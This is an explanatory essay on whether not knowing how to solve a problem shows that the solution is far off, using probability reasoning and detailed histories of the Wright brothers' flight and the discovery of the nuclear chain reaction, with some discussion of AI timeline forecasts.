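# Does not knowing how to solve a problem show that the solution is far off?

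## The claim and the ideas behind it

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which inventions and discoveries will come, and when. If a technology has a record of steady improvement, forecasters can work from that. Some technologies have no such record, because the people working on the problem do not know how to solve it. Forecasters then often infer that the solution must be decades away because nobody knows how to do it. People have reasoned this way about aeroplanes, atomic energy, fusion power, open problems in mathematics and artificial intelligence (AI).

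On 3 December 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had directed the American scientific war effort, gave a Senate committee an almost pure example of inferring that a solution is far off because nobody knows how to reach it. He was discussing a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes the testimony in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Bush did not think "anyone in the world knows how to do such a thing", and felt confident that nobody would do it for a very long time. The Soviet Union built a rocket of the necessary size, and Sputnik went up in 1957. Bush gave no number, so it is unclear whether twelve years counts as "a very long time".

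### Trends and keys

Forecasting is easiest where some measured quantity has been improving at a steady rate. The standard example is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, started from five data points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law. Each point gave the number of components per chip at which a component cost least to make. By 1965 that number was about 50 and had been doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and predicted that the number would be 65,000 in 1975. Rounding 50 up to 64 and doubling it ten times gives 65,536. The industry reached the predicted number on time. In 1975 Moore lowered the forecast rate to a doubling every two years.

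The slower rate has held up well. An Intel Pentium of 1995 had nearly 5 million transistors. Rubin, an AI processor that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is sixteen doublings in thirty-one years, or one every 1.9 years. This slightly overstates the trend, because Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, as ServeTheHome points out. Counting only one gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

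Pat Gelsinger, while chief executive of Intel, put the doubling time closer to three years, according to EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*, and Live Science's *What is Moore's Law* treats the two-year doubling as long over. If doubling now takes three years, a thousandfold increase, which requires ten doublings, would take thirty years instead of twenty. A forecaster who assumed the old pace would be wrong by ten years. That is a large error, but a measurable one, and the forecaster could see it growing with each generation of chips.

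Progress of this kind is trend-driven, meaning that a measured quantity improves steadily enough for someone to extrapolate it to a date. Moore suggested why this was possible when he wrote that raising yields, the share of devices on a wafer that work, required no fundamental research, "only the engineering effort". Chip makers also helped the trend continue, because they came to treat it as a schedule and worked to keep to it.

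Other problems cannot be solved without a key, meaning an idea, a material or a method that nobody yet has. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical make-up. The key was the spectroscope, which spreads light into its colours so that astronomers can identify the elements that gave it off. According to Clarke, almost the whole of astronomy was astrophysics within fifty years of Comte's death. Plotting the power of telescopes would not have helped Comte predict when astronomers would learn what stars are made of, because a larger image of a star does not show what it contains. An advance whose date depends mainly on when somebody finds the key is a key-driven breakthrough.

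The obstacle to solving a problem can be something other than a missing idea. According to Clarke, Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of an automatic computing machine by 1819 but could not build it because nobody could yet cut cogs and gears precisely enough. About a dozen years after Babbage's death in 1871, a biographer wrote that the machine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Working computers arrived in the 1940s, so the biographer was wrong to say "for ever" but would have been right to say "decades". Any fair collection of cases should include this one, because it shows that when nobody can do something, it is sometimes a long way off.

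The two kinds of progress are harder to separate than the examples suggest, because a problem can depend on a missing insight even while a related trend continues predictably. Luke Muehlhauser discussed what a forecaster would need in *When Will AI Be Created?*, written in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The forecaster needs a measure that improves predictably, and a level of that measure at which the technology will reliably have arrived. Transistor counts meet the first requirement, but Muehlhauser knew of no measure that met both for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Hardware could become sufficient while the software was still missing, and Muehlhauser thought the software would probably require fundamental mathematical insights. The timing of such insights is about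 as hard to predict as when someone would solve each of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim is that not seeing how to solve a problem gives little or no evidence that the solution is far off. The phrase "little or no" leaves a lot unexplained, and two ideas from probability help explain it.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a passenger on a railway platform sees empty track, having thought it equally probable that the next train is near (due within five minutes) or far (an hour away). If a bend hides all but the last stretch of the line, the track will look empty nearly every time, with a probability of, say, 0.95 if the train is near and 1 if it is far. The ratio is about 1.05, so the passenger should move from 50% to 51% in favour of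 "far". If the line is straight instead, and a near train is visible nine times in ten, the probability of seeing empty track is only 0.1 if the train is near and still 1 if it is far. The ratio is then 10, and the passenger should move to 91%. Empty track is stronger evidence on the straight line because the passenger can normally see farther ahead. Much of the argument about ignorance is over whether researchers can usually see a solution coming, as on the straight line, or only when it is very close, as at the bend.

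A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and a breakthrough comes when they roll a 1. The hazard rate is one in twenty, or 5%. The expected wait is twenty years at the start, after three decades of failure, and on the morning of the successful roll, so an observer who gives that estimate just before the breakthrough has not made a mistake. The chance of success within two years is about one in ten, and the chance of no success within twenty years is more than one in three. Real research need not have a constant hazard rate, but the die shows how a long wait can end without warning.

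With that in hand, the claim comes apart into versions that need separate names:

- *No evidence.* "Nobody knows how" is exactly as probable when the solution is near as when it is far. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the observation should not move anyone at all.
- *Weak evidence.* "Nobody knows how" is somewhat more probable when the solution is far. The observation should move people towards "far", but only a little.
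- *No confident date.* Whatever the ratio is, "nobody knows how" is not enough by itself to justify a confident statement such as "at least thirty years".

Taken literally, the no-evidence version is almost certainly wrong. Somebody usually sees how to do a thing shortly before doing it, so universal ignorance must be at least slightly more common when the solution is far off. But this doesn't establish a date. If such ignorance is 1.5 times as likely when the solution is far off as when it is near, someone who began at even odds should end at 60% for "far", which is much less confident than people sound when they announce that a technology is decades off. The weak-evidence and no-confident-date versions are both consistent with that result. Most of the implications for planning depend on the no-confident-date version, which is also the easiest to defend.

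Not knowing how to solve a problem is also no sign that the solution is close, and a long list of past surprises doesn't change that. If the ratio is 1, ignorance is not evidence either way, and if it is above 1, ignorance counts mildly against the solution being close. This is easy to forget. In a talk from about 1970, Clarke said the ultra-intelligent machine would certainly come, though "nobody knows when", and a few sentences later said it would probably come by 2001.

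### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Karl Popper made the core of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that new knowledge shapes history and that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", so nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. The argument is persuasive about the content of the missing idea that would solve a problem, since describing that idea in full would mean already having it. But it doesn't rule out estimating when the idea will arrive. Someone can put odds on a cure for a disease within ten years without knowing what the cure will be. Popper also warned against confusing trends with laws, since a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.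 Despite its name, Moore's Law is a trend in this sense.

Five years later Clarke sorted scientists' bad forecasts into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the relevant facts are all available, but the forecaster will not follow them to their conclusion. Clarke's best-known example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines at about the time the Wright brothers were building one. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. Comte is the model case, and the spectroscope he lacked is very nearly a "key" in the sense used here.

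The distinction is useful because people say "nobody knows how" in both situations. Clarke counts Bush's doubt about intercontinental rockets as a failure of nerve. Once people knew that the bomb weighed five tons, anyone could work out that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. On this reading, no essential idea was missing in 1945, only the willingness to build something very large. But Bush had also doubted that anyone could aim such a rocket at a particular city, and Clarke's weight calculation doesn't address that.

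The modern form of the claim developed in arguments about AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that because nobody knows how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, nobody can have much confidence that it will arrive in the next few decades, but nobody can rule out unforeseen advances either. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem in need of new insight, which Moore's Law would not supply. They also admitted that the field had an embarrassing history of overoptimism, most famously at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers badly underestimated the difficulty. They concluded that safety planning should allow for the possibility that AI arrives in the medium term.

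In 2013, Muehlhauser considered it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. Muehlhauser thought these limits constrained a forecaster quite a lot, but they seem rather loose. Someone who gave AI a 1% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 65% chance of taking more than 100 would satisfy both limits and have little reason to hurry.

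Eliezer Yudkowsky, the lead author of the 2010 paper, argued in 2017 that AI would have no "fire alarm", meaning no public signal that made it respectable to act. He held that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, and cited Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi as people who had misjudged their own inventions. This comes close to the no-evidence version. In the same argument he also made a weaker claim, that what an average researcher knows is not strong evidence about timing, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. He doubted that anyone could often date such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

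In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Its online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, states the symmetrical claim most plainly. It says that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far off, and that nobody knows that it is imminent either. Even Leo Szilard, who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction, could not have written in 1939 that the bomb would be ready in six years.

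These four statements about AI all come from one small circle of people who wanted others to start preparing early. That is no reason to think the statements wrong, but they should not count as four independent opinions.

### The main objections

Some critics reply that not knowing how to solve a problem is evidence that the solution is far off, because when a problem is about to be solved, somebody can usually see how. Others doubt that many problems lack a trend to extrapolate, and expect anyone who looks hard enough to find some measured quantity that had been rising for years before the solution. Muehlhauser concedes to them that simple extrapolation was hard to beat in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large collection of political forecasts.

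The remaining complaint is that the famous cases are hand-picked, because people retell the stories in which an expert said "never" and was soon proved wrong, and forget the ones in which the expert was right. A version of this complaint appeared in *Nature* in March 1936, in a review of a book on space travel published the year before by P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society. Cleator had asked readers to remember that heavier-than-air flight had once seemed impossible too. The reviewer answered that such an analogy might mislead, and in this case did. Sputnik went up twenty-one years later, and Clarke quotes the review with relish. The reviewer was wrong about rockets but had a point about the reasoning, since the success of one supposedly impossible machine was very little evidence that another would fly.

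## Powered flight

For most of the sixty years before the Wright brothers flew, the people who were wrong about when powered flight would come were those who expected it soon. Writers who argue that not knowing how to solve a problem doesn't show that the solution is far off nearly always cite the aeroplane. They usually quote a pessimistic remark that Wilbur Wright made in 1901, and they tend to leave out the earlier decades.

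### Early promises

In 1843 two English engineers, William Henson and John Stringfellow, tried to raise money for an airline that would carry passengers and mail in a steam-driven monoplane with a 150-foot wingspan. Prints went on sale showing the plane flying over London and the pyramids. Their models could not stay in the air, and Henson emigrated to the United States a few years later. A sceptic who told their investors that powered flight was at least fifty years away would have been right, since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903.

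By the 1890s engines were much lighter, and several well-known men thought an engine was most of what a flying machine needed. According to *What Dreams We Have*, the National Park Service's history of the Wrights in Dayton, Ohio, the French engineer Clément Ader got a steam-powered machine off the ground in October 1890. It covered 185 feet at a height of eight inches but had no stability. Hiram Maxim, known for his machine gun, believed a light engine was the only important thing still missing. He built a four-ton biplane with two 180-horsepower steam engines and ran it along rails. On 31 July 1894 it rose several inches, broke away from its guard rails and crashed.

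Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had better grounds for hope. On 6 May 1896 his unmanned, steam-driven model made two successful flights, and he came to think that he only had to enlarge it to carry a man. He asked the War Department for $50,000, and in 1899 the government granted him half, with the prospect of the rest. The Wrights and most of their neighbours had no doubt that he would succeed, according to *An Inkling of an Idea*, an account of how the brothers took up flying.

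### Denials

Other scientists had ruled flight out. Lord Kelvin, Britain's most eminent physicist, refused to join the Aeronautical Society in December 1896, seven months after Langley's model flew, because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Collections of quotations also credit him with saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but that statement is much harder to trace. A year after Kelvin's refusal, the *Washington Post* printed "It is a fact that man can't fly", according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. Wilbur Wright testified in 1909 that people had by common consent made flight "the standard of impossibility", in a deposition included in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write Home*.

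The astronomer Simon Newcomb, Clarke's favourite example of a failure of nerve, gave reasons for his doubts. In an essay of September 1901, he thought that carrying even one man through the air at will would take some new metal or some new force. He argued from scale. If every dimension of a flying machine is doubled, its weight goes up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. The arithmetic is right, but it rules out much less than Newcomb supposed, because lift grows with the square of speed. A machine with twice the load on each square foot can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. A designer also doesn't have to enlarge every part in proportion.

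### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

The Wrights made and sold bicycles. They took up flight seriously in 1899 and built their first full-size glider the next year. In a September 1900 letter in Smithsonian Education's collection, Wilbur told his father that flight was possible, but that he had no strong expectation of solving the problem "at the present time or possibly any time".

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider was the largest anyone had tried to fly, but it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and when Wilbur tried to turn it one way, it sometimes swung the other. They left their camp at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in late August. On the way home Wilbur told Orville that flight was a long way off, though accounts differ on how long he said it would take.

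- *Fifty years.* Wilbur gave this figure himself, in a speech accepting a medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, according to Aviation Quotations. Simanaitis (2014) dates the award three days later. In one English wording Wilbur laments his "inability as a prophet" and in another, on Quotewise, his "impotence", but both have the year 1901 and the figure of fifty.
- *Not within our lifetime.* This also comes from Wilbur, in a first-person account of the 1901 season that Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces without naming the original document. He predicted, he says there, that men would fly some day, but not while he and Orville were alive.
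- *A thousand years.* This is Orville's recollection, and it reached print through the journalist Fred C. Kelly, whose biography *The Wright Brothers* came out in 1943. Orville had read the manuscript and corrected its errors, so he presumably accepted the line, but by then the conversation was forty-two years old and Wilbur had been dead for thirty-one.

Wilbur's two versions nearly agree, since in 1951 he would have been 84 and Orville about 80. They are also the better evidence, because they come from the man who made the prediction, one of them a little over seven years later. Wilbur may have blurted out the thousand years on the train, or the figure may have been exaggerated as the story was retold. Kelly did not always present it as Wilbur's exact words. O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not* quotes a passage in which Kelly only reports that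 Wilbur "didn't think man would fly in a thousand years". Time nevertheless prints the remark as a direct quotation. Writers on AI have used both figures. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives fifty years, and the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives a thousand.

Even the fifty-year version needs some caution. Wilbur was joking at his own expense to people who had just given him a medal, and he added, wrongly, that he had refrained from all prediction ever since. On 1 January of the same year, he had told the engineer Octave Chanute that he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). The exact number is therefore unreliable, but it seems safe enough to say that he was badly discouraged in August 1901 and did not expect to see anyone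 fly.

### What was missing

Wilbur had decided early that the unsolved problem was control. A boat or a carriage steers only left and right, but an aeroplane can yaw (nose left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (one wing up, the other down). Designers already had a rudder for yaw and an elevator, a hinged horizontal surface, for pitch, but hardly anyone had worked on roll. Most experimenters wanted a machine that would keep itself level, because they thought gusts came too quickly for a pilot to respond. In his September 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur compared a falling sheet of paper to an untrained horse and said that men would have to learn to manage this sort of steed.

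In July 1899 Wilbur Wright was idly twisting an empty inner-tube box in the bicycle shop when he noticed that its ends turned to opposite angles while the box held its shape. A pair of wings, braced one above the other, could twist in the same way. The side that met the air at the steeper angle would get more lift and rise. This "wing warping" worked on a kite that summer, but in 1901 it made the brothers' glider turn the wrong way, because the wing with more lift also had more drag and fell behind. In 1902 they added a fixed vertical tail, which corrected the turns but created a new problem: the glider could slide sideways into the ground. Orville worked out one sleepless night that the tail ought to move, and Wilbur suggested connecting it to the warping wires so the pilot would not have another control to handle. With that change, the glider became the first aircraft a pilot could fully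 control.

The poor lift had a separate cause. Designers of the time calculated lift by multiplying four numbers: a constant for the pressure of air, the area of the wing, the square of the airspeed, and a coefficient that depended on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant, 0.005, came from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton and had been in use for nearly 150 years. The coefficients came from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The Wrights had expected from these figures that their 1900 glider would carry a pilot in a wind of 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted at three degrees. It needed a wind of more than 25 miles an hour and a tilt of nearly twenty degrees.

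The brothers worked out that Smeaton's constant should be 0.0033. That value lowers the lift at any speed by a third and raises the necessary wind from 21 miles an hour to about 26. It would account for the stronger wind, but not the steeper angle. Something was also wrong with the wings, or at least with applying Lilienthal's coefficients to them, since he had measured those for one particular shape.

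So the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 to make their own measurements. It was a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and they made balances for it out of bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades. In about three weeks that December they tested 38 model wings. They used the results to build a glider with wings 32 feet long and five feet from front to back, compared with 22 feet by seven for the 1901 wings. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides in it in the autumn of 1902.

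The last problem was the propeller. The Wrights had hoped to borrow a theory from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders didn't have one. After weeks of heated argument, the brothers came to see a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, so they could design it from their wind-tunnel measurements. French aviators who inspected Wilbur's machine in 1908 were surprised at how little power it needed. According to the press reports in *Wilbur Wright in France 1908-09* (2017), they thought their own machines needed at least 50 horsepower. Wilbur flew on 25, with propellers turning less than half as fast as theirs.

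The brothers' mood changed much faster than the technology. On 24 October 1901, about two months after the train journey, Wilbur wrote to his father that they were preparing a table they were certain would be much more accurate than Lilienthal's. Nothing had flown since the journey, and they had only learned that the published figures were wrong. Orville said long afterwards that this was encouraging, because it meant that they needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible. By June 1903, with the propellers built but untested, Orville asked a friend whether it wasn't astonishing that these secrets had been "preserved for so many years just so that we could discover them".

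### Autumn 1903

The Wright brothers left for Kitty Hawk on 23 September 1903, vowing to stay until they succeeded. On 7 October Langley's full-size machine was launched from the roof of a houseboat and went straight into the Potomac. Two days later Orville wrote in his diary, "We started assembly today" (quoted in *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an encyclopaedia article about the *New York Times* editorial of that name). The editorial, published the same day, is the one that writers on forecasting now quote most. It supposed that nature might take a thousand years to give easy flight to a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand years if the bird had no wings, and that mathematicians and mechanics might therefore build a flying machine in one million to ten million years. It gave no reason for making engineers a thousand times slower than nature, and its writer seems to have been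 enjoying Langley's embarrassment more than making a forecast.

Newcomb returned to the subject on 22 October, asking how a flying machine could ever stop, since it would fall "a dead mass" once it slowed down. Wilbur had addressed this three years earlier in a letter to his father, explaining that if the engine failed, a machine under proper control would descend slowly and land safely. By the time Newcomb's article appeared, the brothers had landed a machine with no engine hundreds of times.

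Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December. He gave up, believing that success would still take years of research. On 17 December, the Wrights made four flights. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the last 852 feet in 59 seconds.

### Looking for a trend

For someone in 1900 trying to predict from a graph when powered flight would arrive, the obvious thing to plot was engine power relative to weight. Flight needs a certain amount of power for each pound of weight, and engines had been getting lighter for decades.

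Engines were already lighter for their power than the Wrights needed. The brothers asked manufacturers for an engine of about eight horsepower that weighed no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower, and Orville recalled that lighter, more powerful engines already existed. Stringfellow had won a prize in 1868 for a steam engine rated at about 13 pounds per horsepower, and the petrol engine in Langley's machine weighed about four pounds per horsepower. In December 1905 the Wrights told the French journal *L'Aérophile* that people were wrong to blame the failures of the nineteenth century on a lack of light motors, and that motors designed fifty years earlier would work well in a properly designed aeroplane.

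The Wrights had an interest in making their own contribution sound decisive, but the power and weight of whole machines support their account. Maxim's biplane of 1894 had one horsepower for every 25 pounds or less. The Wrights' machine of 1905 weighed 925 pounds, and contemporary reports put its engine at anywhere from 12 to 21 horsepower, or 44 pounds per horsepower at best. Maxim's machine therefore had nearly twice the power for its weight, eleven years earlier, but rose only a few inches off its rails. Anyone who used engines to forecast flight would have expected it by the mid-1890s, and Maxim made roughly that mistake.

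Engines partly explain the French flights. A powerful enough motor can get an inefficient aeroplane into the air, and French experimenters were flying by 1906 with machines much cruder than the Wrights'. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew in a circle. Scientific American observed that this matched what the Wrights had done more than two years before, though Farman's machine could lift hardly any fuel. It looks as if the trend in engines would have produced some sort of aeroplane within several years of 1903 even if Wilbur Wright had given up on flight. But a forecaster in 1900 would have needed to know how much power an inefficient aeroplane requires to predict the date, and nobody had yet built an aeroplane that flew.

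Glide distance is a worse guide to how close powered flight was. Lilienthal had glided more than 750 feet before his death in 1896, and the Wrights' best glide in 1901 was 389 feet, so a graph drawn that year would have shown distances falling. A pilot can also glide farther by starting from a higher hill, without any advance in knowledge.

The literature on flight had grown, but its size was a poor measure of knowledge. When Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian in 1899, its staff could recommend Chanute's survey of the whole field, Langley's experiments and three volumes of an aeronautical annual. But Wilbur later testified that probably ninety per cent of the thousands of pages in print was false. People were also leaving the field. Lilienthal was dead, and Wilbur recalled that men of the highest standing had admitted defeat one by one. An observer who judged the field by its activity in 1900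 might reasonably have concluded that it was winding down.

The best forecast that year, Wilbur Wright's, gave no date. He told his father in September that once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved". He was right about the order of events. The brothers had full control in October 1902 and flew with an engine fourteen months later. In between, they and the few people who followed their work closely had good reason to think that powered flight was near. A steady trend appeared only after the first powered flights. The Wrights' longest flight grew from 852 feet in December 1903 to 24 miles in October 1905, doubling about every three months. Fred C. Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* attributes much of the later improvement to grease cups and a larger fuel tank.

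### Five years of disbelief

Most people did not notice the Wright brothers' early flights. *How The Airplane Learned To Fly*, in Invention & Technology, counts 154 flights in 1904 and 1905 over a cow pasture outside Dayton, with a public road and an electric tramway along one side. The brothers invited reporters to the first trial in 1904, but the engine malfunctioned and the machine went about sixty feet. A few reporters came back the next day, when the engine was still giving trouble, and none returned after that. Tram passengers later called at the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why the paper had printed nothing. Its former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

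Kelly, who was the Wrights' authorised biographer and got much of the story from Orville, thinks the journalists invented the brothers' secrecy afterwards to cover their embarrassment. But a Mr Weaver, who visited Dayton in December 1905 to check the reports for a relative in Paris, wrote in a letter at the time that the Wrights had kept their flights as secret as possible and flew between trams. They also stopped flying in October 1905 when a crowd turned up with cameras. Weaver easily found witnesses, though, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

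People doubted the Wright brothers' flights partly because each group took another's silence as evidence. Kelly describes train passengers who saw something in the air and decided that it could not be a flying machine, since the newspapers would have mentioned one. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the flights for the same reason, arguing that American reporters would surely have found out about anything so sensational. Editors, meanwhile, had read in articles by Newcomb and others that such flight was impossible.

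Only some Europeans believed the Wrights, though *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Historic Wings, 2016) describes the reaction in Europe as far more welcoming. *L'Aérophile* accepted their account in January 1906, after Weaver's letter and a French reporter's visit to Dayton, but most French aviators did not. In late 1907 Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro-Club, told a meeting that the famous Wright brothers "may claim all they wish" (translation printed with Chanute, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). Other inventors' failures made matters worse. Wilbur complained in January 1908 that his real difficulty was convincing army officials that an aeroplane could be practical, and that every French mishap added to their doubts (Wright, 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

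On 8 August 1908, at a racecourse near Le Mans, Wilbur took off in front of a small crowd that included Archdeacon and the aviator Louis Blériot. He flew two circles and landed after a minute and 45 seconds. French doubts more or less ended that evening. The reporter from *Le Matin* wrote, "A legend disappears; a mystery is dispelled." According to Smithsonian Magazine, the wider public did not understand the achievement until 1909, when Wilbur flew over Manhattan.

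## The nuclear chain reaction

Writers on forecasting cite atomic energy almost as often as the aeroplane. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed it in 1933, and nine years later Enrico Fermi had a chain reaction running in Chicago. The case is useful because in the last year before Fermi's reaction the outcome depended on a single number that physicists measured repeatedly, whereas for decades before that they had nothing to measure.

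### Neutrons and the factor k

When a neutron, an uncharged particle, hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split in two, which is called fission. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about ninety early reactors and test structures, each fission releases millions of times as much energy as any chemical reaction, along with two or three new neutrons. A chain reaction occurs when those neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn.

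Many neutrons never split a nucleus. Some escape through the surface, impurities absorb some, and the uranium absorbs others without splitting. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on the multiplication factor, k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, gives the example of 100 neutrons producing 105, so that k is 1.05. After a hundred generations at that rate, there are about 130 times as many neutrons as at the start. If 100 neutrons produce only 99, nearly two-thirds are gone after a hundred generations, and the reaction dies out.

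A larger structure loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons escape through the surface but cause fissions throughout the volume. Physicists therefore quoted k for an imaginary structure of infinite size, from which no neutrons escape. If that value was below 1, adding more of the same material would never start a chain reaction.

### Soddy, Wells and "moonshine"

Early optimists about atomic energy were as premature as Henson and Stringfellow had been about airlines. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked out the basic facts of radioactivity with Rutherford, suggested in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) that people who could release the energy in matter might thaw the frozen poles. Someone who replied that nobody knew how to do this and that it would take at least thirty years would have been right.

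H. G. Wells dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's book. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who read the novel in 1932, recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that Wells put the discovery of artificial radioactivity (making ordinary elements radioactive) in 1933 and a world war with atomic bombs in 1956. The French physicists Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced artificial radioactivity early in 1934, so Wells was almost exactly right about the discovery, but his date for the bombs was eleven years too late. He had no method for either date, and one novelist's lucky guess is not much evidence that anyone could have forecast these developments.

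Rutherford spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and reports of his words differ. In *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing" and said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of "these atoms" was talking moonshine. *Nature* printed "the merest moonshine". The wire story that reached New Zealand, in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), reported more bluntly that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, which Szilard's editors quote in a footnote, has Rutherford saying that nobody could control atomic energy to any commercial value and that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

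The words "these atoms" matter because Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired beams of charged particles at a target. Nearly all the particles missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released. He was right about that method, but if Eve's version is accurate, he generalized from one bad method to all possible methods, the kind of error Clarke called a failure of imagination. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, in Rutherford's own laboratory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that Rutherford dismissed energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until five years after the speech.

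### Szilard's search

Szilard had fled Germany that spring and was living in London. He read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and was thinking about it on a walk when, crossing Southampton Row, he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* repeats the historian Richard Rhodes's version, in which Szilard has something like a vision at the kerb. In Szilard's own account, dictated twenty-seven years later, he had no idea how to find such an element or what experiments he would need. The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when he began filing patent applications. He later assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

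Szilard started with beryllium because published figures implied that its nucleus was heavy enough to break up and release a neutron. Those figures included an incorrect mass for helium, and the beryllium nucleus was actually too light. He then thought of hiring somebody to test all 92 elements, which he estimated would cost £2,000. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. In 1938 Szilard spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, studying puzzling results with indium, and found that he could explain them without assuming that neutrons split it.

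Szilard had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone, but he gave it up on 21 December 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Sixteen days later, on 6 January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed fission. Szilard cancelled his letter by telegram on 26 January. He remembered hearing the news before the letter reached London, but that is unlikely, because his editors' dates put the telegram five weeks after the letter.

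His few failures were only weak evidence about the remaining elements. Suppose he had initially put the chance that some element would work at 50%, with all 92 equally likely to be the one. Ruling out two of them has a likelihood ratio of 92 to 90, or about 1.02, and should have lowered his estimate to 49.5%. The real drop should have been larger, though still small, because beryllium was more promising than most elements.

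Uranium was one of the remaining elements, and Szilard's 1934 application had named it, along with thorium, as an element whose nucleus had surplus energy. In the same year Fermi, then in Rome, bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising, thinking he had made new, heavier elements. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), nobody understood for five years what he had done. The discovery of fission could easily have come in 1934, and a forecaster could not have known that it would come in 1938 instead.

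### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent

Hahn and Strassmann, in Berlin, had found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus weighs little more than half as much as a uranium nucleus, so the uranium could not have become barium by losing a small piece. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and that the missing mass had turned into energy.

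Fermi wrote in 1946 that until then physicists had generally thought a large-scale release of nuclear energy would need "the discovery of some new phenomenon". Esposito and Pisanti (2008) quote the passage in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*, at the start of their account of his wartime papers. Fermi was writing in hindsight, but he was describing physicists who knew they were missing something essential. A physicist could have said the same in 1909, thirty-three years before the first reactor, or in the autumn of 1938, four years before it. The case strongly supports the version of the claim that says we can't confidently date a solution from not knowing how to reach it, since the same statement of ignorance was true at both times and would not have helped to distinguish them.

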